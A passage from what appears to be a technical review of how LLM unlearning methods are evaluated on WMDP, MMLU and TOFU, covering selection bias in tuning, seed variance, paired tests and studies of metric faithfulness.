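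People ask harmless questions that name a virus, about school closures, airline prices or their own vaccinations, even though nobody puts one among the answers to a question about contract law. An average over everyday prompts would conceal the problem again. If one prompt in a hundred names a virus, a 28-point fall in accuracy on those prompts lowers the average by only 0.28 points, about as little as the collapse in virology accuracy lowers the MMLU score. A medical student might name a virus in most prompts.

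In a third example, a method exploited a difference between the two sets of questions. The first version of ECO trained its WMDP classifier on the test questions themselves. Every prompt began with a line naming the subject, and the word "college" appears in many MMLU subject names but in none of the WMDP ones. Thaker and colleagues report that the classifier separated the two sets perfectly by relying on this line. Without it, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than a coin toss. The method's high utility score had therefore depended on a heading that no user would type.

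Most of the same team later built *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for forget and retain sets that overlap. Some of its queries combine the two, so a method can't do well just by recognising which set a prompt came from. Fan and colleagues note that its robustness tests consider only relearning, in which the model trains again on material from the forgotten field. Overlap also makes it harder to decide what the right response is. Everyone can agree which half of a prompt about two invented authors the model should answer, but they may not agree on how it should respond to a question about how a real virus enters a cell.

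### Who decides what the model may lose

Some loss of knowledge close to the target may be acceptable. Thaker and colleagues point out that effective unlearning should lower accuracy on harmless questions that depend on knowledge the model was meant to forget. A drop in the virology score could therefore reflect either damage or successful unlearning.

Li and colleagues had to make such judgements when they chose the WMDP questions. Viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells, are important in gene therapy, but they thought that the general public would gain little from wide access to information about them, and that it could do harm. A patient considering gene therapy might disagree. In the first version of the benchmark, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions, nearly a quarter, are on this topic. Anyone who reports a lower score on these questions as a success has accepted Li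 and colleagues' judgement.

The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because most of the knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. Li and colleagues therefore expect unlearning to be more useful in biology. They propose keeping the base model available to approved users, which would reduce the loss for people who can prove who they are and why they want it. Students and volunteer maintainers of free software might find this harder to prove.

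Lee and colleagues found that hazardous biology questions and general virology questions overlap in a model's activations. They recorded the activations of a model trained with their method as it processed every WMDP biology question and every MMLU virology question, then reduced them to two dimensions. Of the virology questions, 43% fell within the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. The model may still distinguish the two kinds, since the full activations have 5,120 dimensions and a difference could lie in those lost in the reduction. But the overlap suggests that a method that disturbs one region of the activations will often affect both kinds of question.

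An unlearning method's developers shouldn't draw the boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge after seeing the results, because they could then call any loss acceptable. A benchmark can't settle it for everyone either. As Lee and colleagues observe, the boundary differs between deployments, and a hospital's assistant needs virology that a shop's chatbot doesn't. The company that deploys the model is best placed to decide, provided it does so before unlearning and publishes its decision. It should consult biosecurity specialists about the danger, and doctors, teachers and network defenders about what they would lose. For the most dangerous material, a regulator would have to set a minimum, since most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company.

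The company could sort the test questions into those the model must fail, those it must still answer correctly, and those it is allowed to fail. Several independent raters should do the sorting, and a report should say how often they disagreed. Utility would then mean accuracy on the questions the model must still answer correctly, reported by subject. These questions would include prompts that mention hazardous topics in passing. The fall in introductory virology from 52.4% to 22.9% after CUT would not count against the method if the company had decided that its model could lose that subject. A hospital that had listed virology as essential would have to reject the model, even though MMLU as a whole dropped by only 1.5 points.

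## Tuning, checkpoint selection and statistical reporting

Researchers usually train many versions of an unlearned model and pick one to report in a row of the results table. They choose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), how heavily to weight forgetting, which layers to change, how many steps to train, and which saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, to keep. They also choose the prompt template and how to read off the answer. For instance, Easley and Farquhar add up the model's values for equivalent tokens, such as "a" and "A", before comparing the options, and found that this changed the model's answer in many cases.

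Training loss is a poor guide for these choices. Yang and colleagues tracked it while unlearning 10% of TOFU's fictional authors from a Llama model with one billion parameters. The loss kept moving in one direction, while the balance between forgetting and retention on the test first improved and then got worse. They tuned each method seven times on TOFU and report that the best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. Researchers therefore have to tune again for each new model. Each time they need a score that resembles the final test, and many use the final test itself.

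### How selection lowers a forget score

Suppose that a researcher tries 20 settings and that all of them are equally good. Each would score 27% on an endless supply of questions like WMDP's biology questions. On the actual 1,273, each score has a standard error $\sigma$ of about 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of $m$ scores is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest}] = 27 - c_m\,\sigma$$

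where $c_m$ is 1.16 for five settings, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 settings, the lowest score is about 2.3 points below the true value. The researcher reports 24.7%, which looks like complete forgetting, although none of the 20 models is that close to guessing.

The errors aren't really independent, because all 20 models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many questions that this family of models finds easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared part of the error has no influence on which score is lowest. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings, the gap shrinks to

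$$c_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

That is 1.6 points if the correlation is 0.5 and 1.0 if it is 0.8. The correlation depends on how similar the models' answers are. It should be high on MMLU, where the versions retain most of the base model's knowledge, and lower on WMDP if their answers there are guesses that differ from one version to another.

Training also adds random variation. The same setting gives a somewhat different model each time, because details such as the order of the training text are random. If this makes scores vary by three points from run to run, picking the lowest of 20 runs lowers the score by about a further five points. If the developer releases the selected model, this reduction is real, because it comes from the model's weights. But the result overstates how well the method will work for the next person who uses it.

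All this assumes equally good settings. When one setting is much better than the others, it wins on merit and selection adds little.

### How published papers choose

Li and colleagues plotted their hyperparameter search as accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, two of the three benchmarks in their final table. They mention no separate validation questions in the main text, which would have let them choose a setting without looking at the test. A two-point error would hardly affect their main comparison, because CUT lowered biology accuracy by 36 points. It would matter more for the claim that accuracy fell nearly to guessing.

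Lee and colleagues chose each method's setting by SU-F1, their composite of WMDP biology and MMLU virology, and report the same score on the same questions. They describe no validation set. The virology test has only 166 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. For Token Inoculation on Qwen2.5-14B, SU-F1 has an error of about 0.03, nearly all of it from virology. Selection among a handful of settings could explain a lead of that size, but it can't explain the method's lead of 0.143 over RMU on that model.

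A selection rule can also go wrong without any noise. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, propose a variant of gradient ascent that presses hardest on the words the model is least sure of. For TOFU they choose each method's best setting by a product, in which lower is better:

$$\text{Agg} = -\log(\text{forget quality}) \times \text{percentage loss of utility}$$

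An untouched model has lost no utility, so its product is zero, which is better than nearly all of the unlearned models score. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues discard settings whose first factor is above 12. On the smallest forget set, however, the untouched Llama-2-7B has a first factor of only 2.896, so it passes. For a baseline that applies the forget loss only to nouns, the setting they selected on this set exactly matches the untouched model on both the first factor and a test of privacy leakage, so the rule seems to have picked a version that had unlearned almost nothing.

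In their WMDP experiments, Yang and colleagues also used the scores they report to guide their search. To avoid repeated tuning, they train two versions of a model that differ only in the random seed, then mix their weights with those of the original model in several proportions. Testing a mixture takes far less time than training a model, and on TOFU this saved about 70% of the computing time. Compared with the best of six tuned runs of Zephyr-7B, the mixtures lowered average accuracy on WMDP by 0.7 to 1.4 points and raised MMLU accuracy by 0.3 to 4.9 points, depending on the method. Part of the gain on WMDP could come from choosing among half a dozen mixtures, although the tuned models were selected in a similar way. The largest gains on MMLU are much bigger than selection could produce on a test of about 14,000 questions.

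Researchers can keep the selection effect out of the reported score by dividing the questions before tuning starts. Choosing the setting on 400 of the biology questions and reporting accuracy on the other 873 raises the standard error from 1.2 points to 1.5. Near-duplicate questions have to go on the same side of the split. To score every question, researchers can choose the setting on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Because the halves may favour different settings, this average describes the tuning procedure rather than a single setting.

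### When to stop

Unlearning has no natural stopping point, because more training usually lowers the forget score further and does more damage. Easley and Farquhar stop a run when the model becomes too bad at predicting harmless answers about computing. They measure this by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on a validation subset of their own retain data. Above their limit of 3, a perplexity of about 20, they found that the model's output included nonsense and single words repeated dozens of times. An advantage of this check is that it uses none of the WMDP questions.

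This limit applied only to the baselines, GradDiff and RMU. The paper's own method ran until it reached its target, an accuracy below 38% on WMDP's cyber questions. By the end, GradDiff had raised the retain loss of Gemma 2 9B by 1.9 and lowered cyber accuracy by only 1.1 points. An earlier GradDiff checkpoint would probably have shown less damage, but with so little forgetting it could hardly have outperformed the paper's method. RMU's retain loss hadn't risen, so the limit can't have ended its runs.

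Stopping at a target accuracy is also a form of selection. Suppose the true accuracy has levelled off at 39% and the measured value varies by about a point between checks. Each check then has a 16% chance of falling below 38%, so the run will stop after about six checks on average, with a recorded score more than a point too low. Easley and Farquhar don't describe using separate WMDP questions for this check. They acknowledge a related problem in their graphs, where their method seems to make sudden progress at the end because every run stops when it is doing well. A fresh set of questions, used once after training stops, would give an unbiased score.

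### Three runs of the same setting

After choosing a setting, Lee and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of SU-F1 across the three runs for models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 families, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Method | Qwen, 14B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 1.5B | Llama, 8B | Phi, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
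| Token Inoculation | 0.831 ± 0.031 | 0.722 ± 0.034 | 0.725 ± 0.018 | 0.639 ± 0.063 | 0.794 ± 0.031 |
| Refusal training | 0.421 ± 0.353 | 0.192 ± 0.111 | 0.570 ± 0.212 | 0.483 ± 0.225 | 0.761 ± 0.156 |
| RMU | 0.688 ± 0.005 | 0.626 ± 0.123 | 0.662 ± 0.024 | 0.455 ± 0.256 | 0.553 ± 0.147 |
| DPO | 0.537 ± 0.120 | 0.351 ± 0.243 | 0.480 ± 0.153 | 0.210 ± 0.363 | 0.373 ± 0.140 |
| NPO | 0.508 ± 0.204 | 0.368 ± 0.050 | 0.440 ± 0.151 | 0.378 ± 0.063 | 0.419 ± 0.282 |

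The figure after the ± sign is a standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for a margin of error. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. That distance is 0.64 for RMU on Llama and 0.88 for refusal training on Qwen2.5-14B, where the interval covers the entire scale from 0 to 1.

Some averages don't resemble any individual run. DPO on Llama has a mean score of 0.210 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.363. For three non-negative scores with that mean, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.364, and it reaches that only if two scores are zero and the third is 0.63. The method apparently did nothing in two runs and worked fairly well in the other. Its average WMDP accuracy of 59.7% also fits this pattern, since two runs at the base model's 71.8% and one at about 35% would give that average. A setting chosen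 because of one lucky run would behave like this, though the published figures don't show how many runs went into the search.

Refusal training on Qwen2.5-14B is unstable in a different way. Its WMDP accuracy averaged 1.9% across three runs, so no run could have been above 5.7%, and all three must have suppressed the hazardous answers. Nearly all the variation in the composite comes from how many harmless virology questions the model also stopped answering. A developer would want to know this, and a table listing the three runs separately would have shown it.

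Token Inoculation has the highest mean on all five models. If the five methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 3,000 times, so it is probably the best of them by this measure. Its lead over the runner-up is clearly larger than the variation between runs on the largest and smallest Qwen models, but not on the other three models. On Phi-4-14B it leads refusal training by 0.033, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.09.

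Results can vary for reasons other than the random seed. In a separate experiment on the components of their method, Lee and colleagues report an SU-F1 of 0.563 for Token Inoculation on the smallest Qwen model, compared with 0.725 in their main table. The standard deviation across seeds, 0.018, is too small to explain that gap, so presumably some setting was different.

### Intervals and paired tests

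An interval over questions indicates how this model would do on other questions of the same kind, which a company needs to know before releasing it. An interval over seeds indicates how another run of the method would turn out, which matters to somebody choosing a method. If the scores from three runs have a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of their mean is 2.9 points, and only more runs will reduce it much, because a larger test has little effect on it.

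Easley and Farquhar show 90% intervals over at least three runs. With three runs, these are about a third narrower than 95% intervals would be. The runs differ only in the order of the training data, so if RMU used the same random vector each time, its interval doesn't include the variation from drawing different vectors.

For two models that have answered the same questions, a paired test is better than comparing two separate intervals. It ignores the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right. McNemar's test uses

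$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that one model scores 30% on the biology questions and another 27%, a difference of 38 questions. If they disagree on 200 questions, $z$ is 2.7 and the difference is convincing. If they disagree on 500, $z$ is 1.7 and it could well be luck. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers can't work this out from a results table. Researchers would have to publish each model's answer to every question, which takes up very little space.

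Even a convincing paired test compares only two sets of weights. Comparing two methods requires several training runs of each, and variation between seeds then matters as much as variation between questions.

### A curve instead of a point

Most methods have a setting that makes unlearning stronger or weaker. Turning it up lowers accuracy on WMDP and eventually on MMLU. If one method scores 28% on WMDP and 54% on MMLU, and another scores 31% and 57%, the first may be better, worse, or just run at a stronger setting. Running each method at several strengths and plotting forgetting against utility usually shows which is true, because one can then compare the methods at equal utility.

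To compare unlearning methods, Koh and colleagues chose versions of a three-billion-parameter model that scored close to 35% on MMLU and compared their accuracy on WMDP. This is fairer than comparing arbitrarily chosen versions, but the original model scored 45.0% on MMLU, so all the versions had lost about half of their lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would release such a model, and the methods could rank differently at 44%.

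The methods weren't matched exactly on MMLU either, where accuracy ranged from 34.3% to 36.2%. Their own method lost about 10 points on MMLU and nearly 17 on the biology questions. At that rate, a difference of 1.9 points on MMLU corresponds to about three points on biology, where all the methods fall within 4.2 points of each other. Their method beat NPO on biology by 0.9 points, or 11 questions.

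Lee and colleagues plot every setting from their search on Qwen2.5-14B, with separate graphs for virology, biology and subjects outside science. In each graph, Token Inoculation's curve is above all the baselines' points over the range of WMDP accuracy it covers. These graphs are better evidence than the one row in their table because they don't depend on how safety and utility are weighted in the composite score.

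A curve drawn through the best points favours methods with more settings, because each setting is another chance of a lucky result. Showing all the points helps, as does choosing points by their scores on validation questions before plotting their test scores. The mixing technique of Yang and colleagues could produce a curve from a single training run. Blending an unlearned model with the original in ten proportions gives ten points, although these may not be the best the method can do at each strength.

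### How hard to tune the baselines

A new method can outperform its competitors because its inventors put more effort into tuning it. The counts alone give no sign of this in Lee and colleagues' search. The table shows the counts for the Qwen models, assuming they ran every combination.

| Method | What they varied | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Token Inoculation | Learning rate | 4 |
| Refusal training | Number of refusal examples | 5 |
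| RMU | Size of the push towards the random direction | 6 |
| DPO | Number of training pairs and two constants in the loss | 12 |
| NPO | Learning rate, a constant in the loss, number of passes | 24 |

But Token Inoculation was also tuned for how much of the hazardous text to mark with the special token, and the main table reports results for the amount that gave the best composite score. RMU's layer was fixed, although Li and colleagues had included the layer in their search.

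Token Inoculation's training data may also have raised its utility scores, because they include 4,089 ordinary multiple-choice questions. In a version trained with a chat format, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MMLU subjects outside science rose from 79.4% to 89.2%. The training is unlikely to have taught the model that much history or law, so it probably got better at answering in the required form. Refusal training used the same retain data, but the paper doesn't indicate that RMU, DPO or NPO did. Their utility scores may therefore be lower partly because the models trained with them lacked practice on multiple-choice questions.

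Easley and Farquhar searched over the learning rate, the retain weight and the range of layers for their own method. For RMU, they searched over the learning rate but otherwise kept close to the published settings, which Li and colleagues had chosen for other models. If good settings transfer as badly as Yang and colleagues report, this difference in tuning puts RMU at a disadvantage.

Running the same number of tuning trials for every method isn't quite fair either, since 20 trials cover one hyperparameter thoroughly but four hardly at all. Giving each method the same computing time and plotting its best validation score against the number of trials would show whether a baseline was still improving when the search ended.

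This is feasible for small models. In Yang and colleagues' WMDP experiments on Zephyr-7B, six runs of a method took about seven hours on one GPU. At that rate, trying 20 settings with three seeds each for seven methods would take roughly 500 hours. A shorter plan is to run each setting once, then train the three that score best on validation questions five more times each with new seeds. That needs 35 runs per method instead of 60 and still gives a usable estimate of the spread across seeds for those three settings.

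## Whether metrics and benchmarks agree

More training runs and fairer tuning make a score more precise, but a precise score may still measure something other than knowledge. Researchers can check this by applying the metric to models whose knowledge is certain because they either taught the models the facts or left the facts out. Dorna and colleagues did this for OpenUnlearning, their shared software library for unlearning experiments, and two 2026 studies follow the same procedure.

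### Testing a metric on models with known knowledge

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B, 30 on data that included the facts in TOFU's forget set (400 questions about 20 invented authors) and 30 on data that didn't. The first 30 learned the facts as the original questions and answers, as reworded answers, or as encyclopedia-style biographies. The other 30 were trained on the rest of TOFU, either alone, with wrong answers to the forget-set questions, or with biographies of celebrities. They used five learning rates and two stopping points for each kind of data. The wrong answers and celebrity biographies serve as controls, because a metric that merely responds to the authors' names or to biographies would give high scores to some of the models that lack the facts.

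Faithfulness measures how well a metric separates the two groups. If $m(P_i)$ is the score of a model with the facts and $m(N_j)$ that of a model without them, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{30 \times 30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\big[m(P_i) > m(N_j)\big]$$

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a metric separates informed models from uninformed ones. The curve plots the share of informed models above a threshold against the share of uninformed models above it, for every possible threshold. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect metric 1.

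Robustness concerns what happens to the score of an unlearned model after a further change. For this, the researchers used roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods. One change was quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, here in 4 bits each. That adds no knowledge, so if a score rises afterwards, the metric had probably missed something. The other change was relearning, a single pass through the forget set, which they also gave to models that had never seen it. If $m$ is higher for more knowledge and $\Delta$ is its rise during relearning, the two robustness scores are

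$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{never learned}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right)$$

$R$ is 0.5 when the unlearned model's score rises twice as fast as the score of a model that has never seen the facts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$. The table shows six of the twelve metrics, including the best and the worst.

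| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Min-K%++ is a membership inference test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. ROUGE, which scores word overlap, ranked the wrong model higher in about 190 of the 900 pairs.

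None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had undergone unlearning. A metric could separate the two groups of models perfectly and still fail to detect facts that an unlearned model retains but leaves out of its answers. Adding a third group, trained on the facts and then trained to refuse, would make the test harder and more relevant.

The robustness test uses unlearned models, but it excludes any that lost more than 20% of their utility and any that the metric being tested doesn't class as unlearned. Strict and lenient metrics are therefore tested on different sets of models. Fast relearning also depends partly on the model, and a metric scores lower for passing one that still had knowledge to recover.

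### One set of models, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues then compared the eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. They scored forgetting with the four best metrics from their test, utility with TOFU's own measure plus a check for gibberish, and privacy with four membership inference tests. A high privacy score means a model looks like one retrained without the forget set. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, and the mean without privacy.

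| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
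| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the right token. AltPO trains it to prefer a plausible alternative answer.)

GradDiff ranks last when the privacy score is included and first when it is left out. The two rankings cover the same models, but the Spearman correlation between them is -0.63, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to -1 for an exact reversal. The authors warn that "different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings", and that the rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change the order.

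Their checkpoint rule probably contributed to the reversal. They chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, which was sensible because a developer wouldn't have a retrained model to compare with. Methods could therefore forget too much during tuning without penalty, which then lowered their scores in the final ranking. The privacy score that changes the ranking also consists of the four metrics that scored lowest in the paper's own robustness test.

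Still, the ranking with privacy is easier to defend. On it, the retrained model, which never saw the facts, scores 0.58, above all eight methods. Without privacy, its forgetting score of 0.31 and utility of 0.99 give 0.47. (The paper prints 0.58 again, apparently carried over.) Six methods beat that score, so the ranking without privacy is rewarding something besides forgetting.

### Looking inside the model

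*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) tested 20 metrics by the same protocol, again with TOFU and Llama-3.2-1B. Lee, Kim and Jo are not the team behind Token Inoculation. Twelve of the metrics come from OpenUnlearning, and four are membership inference tests rescaled against a retrained model. The other four, which include the paper's own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), measure the model's internals.

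UDS relies on activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at one layer with those of another model reading the same text. The receiving model is always the original one, which knows the facts. First, the researchers patch in activations from the retrained model and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. A large fall at layer $l$ means that the original model carries knowledge there that the retrained model lacks. They then do the same with the unlearned model. If $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ are the two falls, the score for one question is

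$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

The sums include only layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the original model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's activations, and a score of 1 means it can recover the answer no better from those activations than from the retrained model's.

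In one example, a model was trained with DPO to decline, with the aim of making it forget that an author writes historical fiction. Patching at layer 9 lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.346 with the retrained model's activations but by only 0.039 with the unlearned model's. The UDS was 0.21. The logit lens, which applies the original model's output step directly to each layer, gave 0.80 on the same scale and would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone. The paper's explanation is that unlearning distorted the activations so that the output step could no longer read them, but the original model's remaining layers could still correct the distortion.

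UDS had the highest overall score, 0.951, with a faithfulness of 0.971 and a robustness of 0.932. The logit lens was second at 0.902 and extraction strength third at 0.875. CKA, which measures how similarly two models represent the same texts, scored lowest at 0.051, mainly because brief relearning changes that similarity a great deal.

The people who proposed UDS also ran the comparison in which it came first, and they changed the robustness formula for the comparison. There is still some reason to take the result seriously, because the faithfulness score doesn't depend on the new formula and UDS leads on that score too. UDS does benefit from using the retrained model, which is closely related to the 30 models without the facts, but CKA has the same advantage and its faithfulness was only 0.648. UDS's lead over the truth ratio, which scored 0.947, is small. With 30 models in each group,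 a score near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, although some of that error is common to both metrics because they scored the same models.

A high UDS could also reflect damage rather than forgetting. Anything that scrambles the activations will lower the answer's probability in the original model, so RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction, might score high without removing the fact. The score is also capped at 1, where a wrecked model gets the same score as a perfectly unlearned one. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore advise checking utility alongside UDS.

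Lee, Kim and Jo's ranking of the eight methods differs greatly from the one in OpenUnlearning. Before they add UDS to the score, AltPO comes first, NPO second and SimNPO third, and GradDiff scores 0.686, compared with 0.009 in OpenUnlearning. The rank correlation between the two is -0.07, although both use the same benchmark, base model, methods and three score categories. The search grids differed somewhat, but it probably mattered more that Lee, Kim and Jo included privacy when they chose each method's checkpoint. Their ranking therefore shows how well a method can do when a retrained model is available to help decide when to stop unlearning, while OpenUnlearning's shows how it does without one.

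### Thirteen metrics for images and text

In *Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026), Chen, He and colleagues extended the test to models that handle images as well as text. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and a benchmark of personal profiles with pictures, and trained models on six versions of the data at five learning rates. BLEU, a machine-translation measure of shared word sequences, scored highest overall at 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.921. Faithfulness was only 0.626 for cloze questions, where the model fills in a blank, and 0.604 for classification questions, where it chooses an answer.

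These two low figures may be due more to the training than to the question format. The fine-tuned model answered 13.5% of the cloze questions about the forget set correctly, and the model that never saw the forget set answered 12.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 96 questions, in which case the models differed by one question. On classification they scored 38.8% and 36.7%. Fine-tuning evidently taught the model little that these questions could reveal, so there was little difference for any metric to detect. Base models score far above chance on WMDP, so these results aren't a reason to distrust its multiple-choice format.

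BLEU's success may also depend on how the answers were worded. In OpenUnlearning, a third of the models with the facts had learned reworded answers, which are harder for a metric based on wording to detect. Chen and colleagues reworded the questions and expanded some answers, but otherwise seem to have kept the original answers, which would favour BLEU and ROUGE-L.

The comparison of unlearning methods treats BLEU only as an auxiliary measure and leaves it out of the composite forgetting score, which includes cloze, classification and ROUGE-L. On that score, the model that learned the facts gets 0.687, the one that didn't gets 0.696, and the best unlearning method gets 0.781. If the score hardly distinguishes a model that learned the facts from one that didn't, the best method's lead of more than 0.08 over both is difficult to interpret as forgetting.

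### What carries over between the studies

The next table compares the metrics that appear in at least two of the three studies and that show the pattern most clearly.

| Metric | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee, Kim and Jo | Faithfulness, Chen and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Lee, Kim and Jo | Overall, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
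| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | – | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The two studies on TOFU rank metrics similarly by faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the twelve metrics they share. The second study may have used models released by the first, so this is closer to a repeated measurement than an independent confirmation. The rankings do not agree for images, where the seven metrics that OpenUnlearning shares with Chen and colleagues have a rank correlation of about -0.3 for faithfulness. With so few metrics, this is no evidence of any relationship.

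The overall order is less stable even on TOFU, where the correlation for the twelve metrics is 0.43. Extraction strength leads these twelve both times, but the truth ratio drops from joint third to ninth. Much of this must come from robustness, and each study defined that differently. Suppose that quantisation raises a knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10. Dorna and colleagues divide the old score by the new one, which gives 0.50. Lee, Kim and Jo also penalise falls, because quantisation can garble a model's output and lower its score without removing any knowledge. Their formula is

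$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{m_{\text{after}} + m_{\text{before}}}$$

and it gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues first turn the score round so that higher means more forgetting, then divide 0.90 by 0.95, which gives 0.95. Their method makes almost any metric with low scores look stable under quantisation, so their figures for it can't be compared with the other two studies'.

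### The same methods on two models

The ranking of unlearning methods can also change with the base model. In their paper on Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues scored four existing methods with SU-F1, their composite of safety and utility, and the ranking differed between Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4.

| Method | SU-F1, Qwen2.5-14B | Rank | SU-F1, Phi-4 | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
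| RMU | 0.688 | 1 | 0.553 | 2 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.537 | 2 | 0.373 | 4 | 4 |
| NPO | 0.508 | 3 | 0.419 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 0.421 | 4 | 0.761 | 1 | 9 |

For $n$ methods without ties, and with $d_i$ the difference between a method's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{4 \times 15} = -0.4$$

Four methods are too few to show that methods that do well on one model tend to do badly on the other, although the correlation of -0.4 suggests it. Nine of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least that negative, so chance alone would produce one 38% of the time.

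The ranks are uncertain too, because the scores vary so much between training runs. Refusal training's average on Qwen2.5-14B has a standard error of about 0.2. If that average had been 0.27 higher, refusal training would have come first on both models and the correlation would have been 0.8. Adding Token Inoculation, which ranks first on both models, raises the correlation from -0.4 to 0.3.

This pair also has the lowest correlation, tied with Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1-8B. The average across all ten pairs of the paper's five models is 0.24. RMU ranks first or second among the four methods on every model. A developer could reasonably conclude that RMU is worth trying on a new model, but would still have to test refusal training, which ranks first on two models and last on two.

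### Invented facts and pretrained knowledge

All three tests of metrics use facts that the researchers taught the models by fine-tuning, so they know which models have them. Language models learn hazardous knowledge during pretraining instead, from papers, textbooks and forum posts that state the same point in different words and connect it to other points. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not reflect how models really learn and unlearn, and call for benchmarks that are more realistic but still controlled. OpenUnlearning can run WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics only on TOFU, as did Lee, Kim and Jo.

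Extraction strength may transfer worst from TOFU to hazardous knowledge. It measures how much of a text a model can complete word for word, which suits TOFU because each fact has one standard wording that the model has seen several times. But a model may have learned what a viral protein does from fifty papers without being able to finish a sentence from any of them. Its extraction strength on the forget documents would then already be low before unlearning, so unlearning could lower it only slightly.

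The truth ratio should be easier to apply, since it needs only right and wrong statements, and WMDP's options supply both. But finding the ratio that indicates ignorance requires a model without the facts. Lee, Kim and Jo partly solved this problem for UDS by leaving out the retrained model and averaging the falls caused by the unlearned model's activations. This ranked their 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as before (a rank correlation of 0.994). But the simplified score lost its scale, so a developer could tell which of two models had forgotten more but not whether either had forgotten enough. UDS also works on short answers, such as a name or a genre. Lee, Kim and Jo leave open how to extend it to long answers or reasoning in several steps, which matter more to somebody who wants to carry out a dangerous procedure.

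Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show how to interpret a test's absolute scores, because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the models. WMDP's four-choice biology test ranks O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model above the ones they trained on filtered data, so its faithfulness score on these models would be perfect. But the filtered models still score well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a developer who used chance as the baseline would misjudge them.

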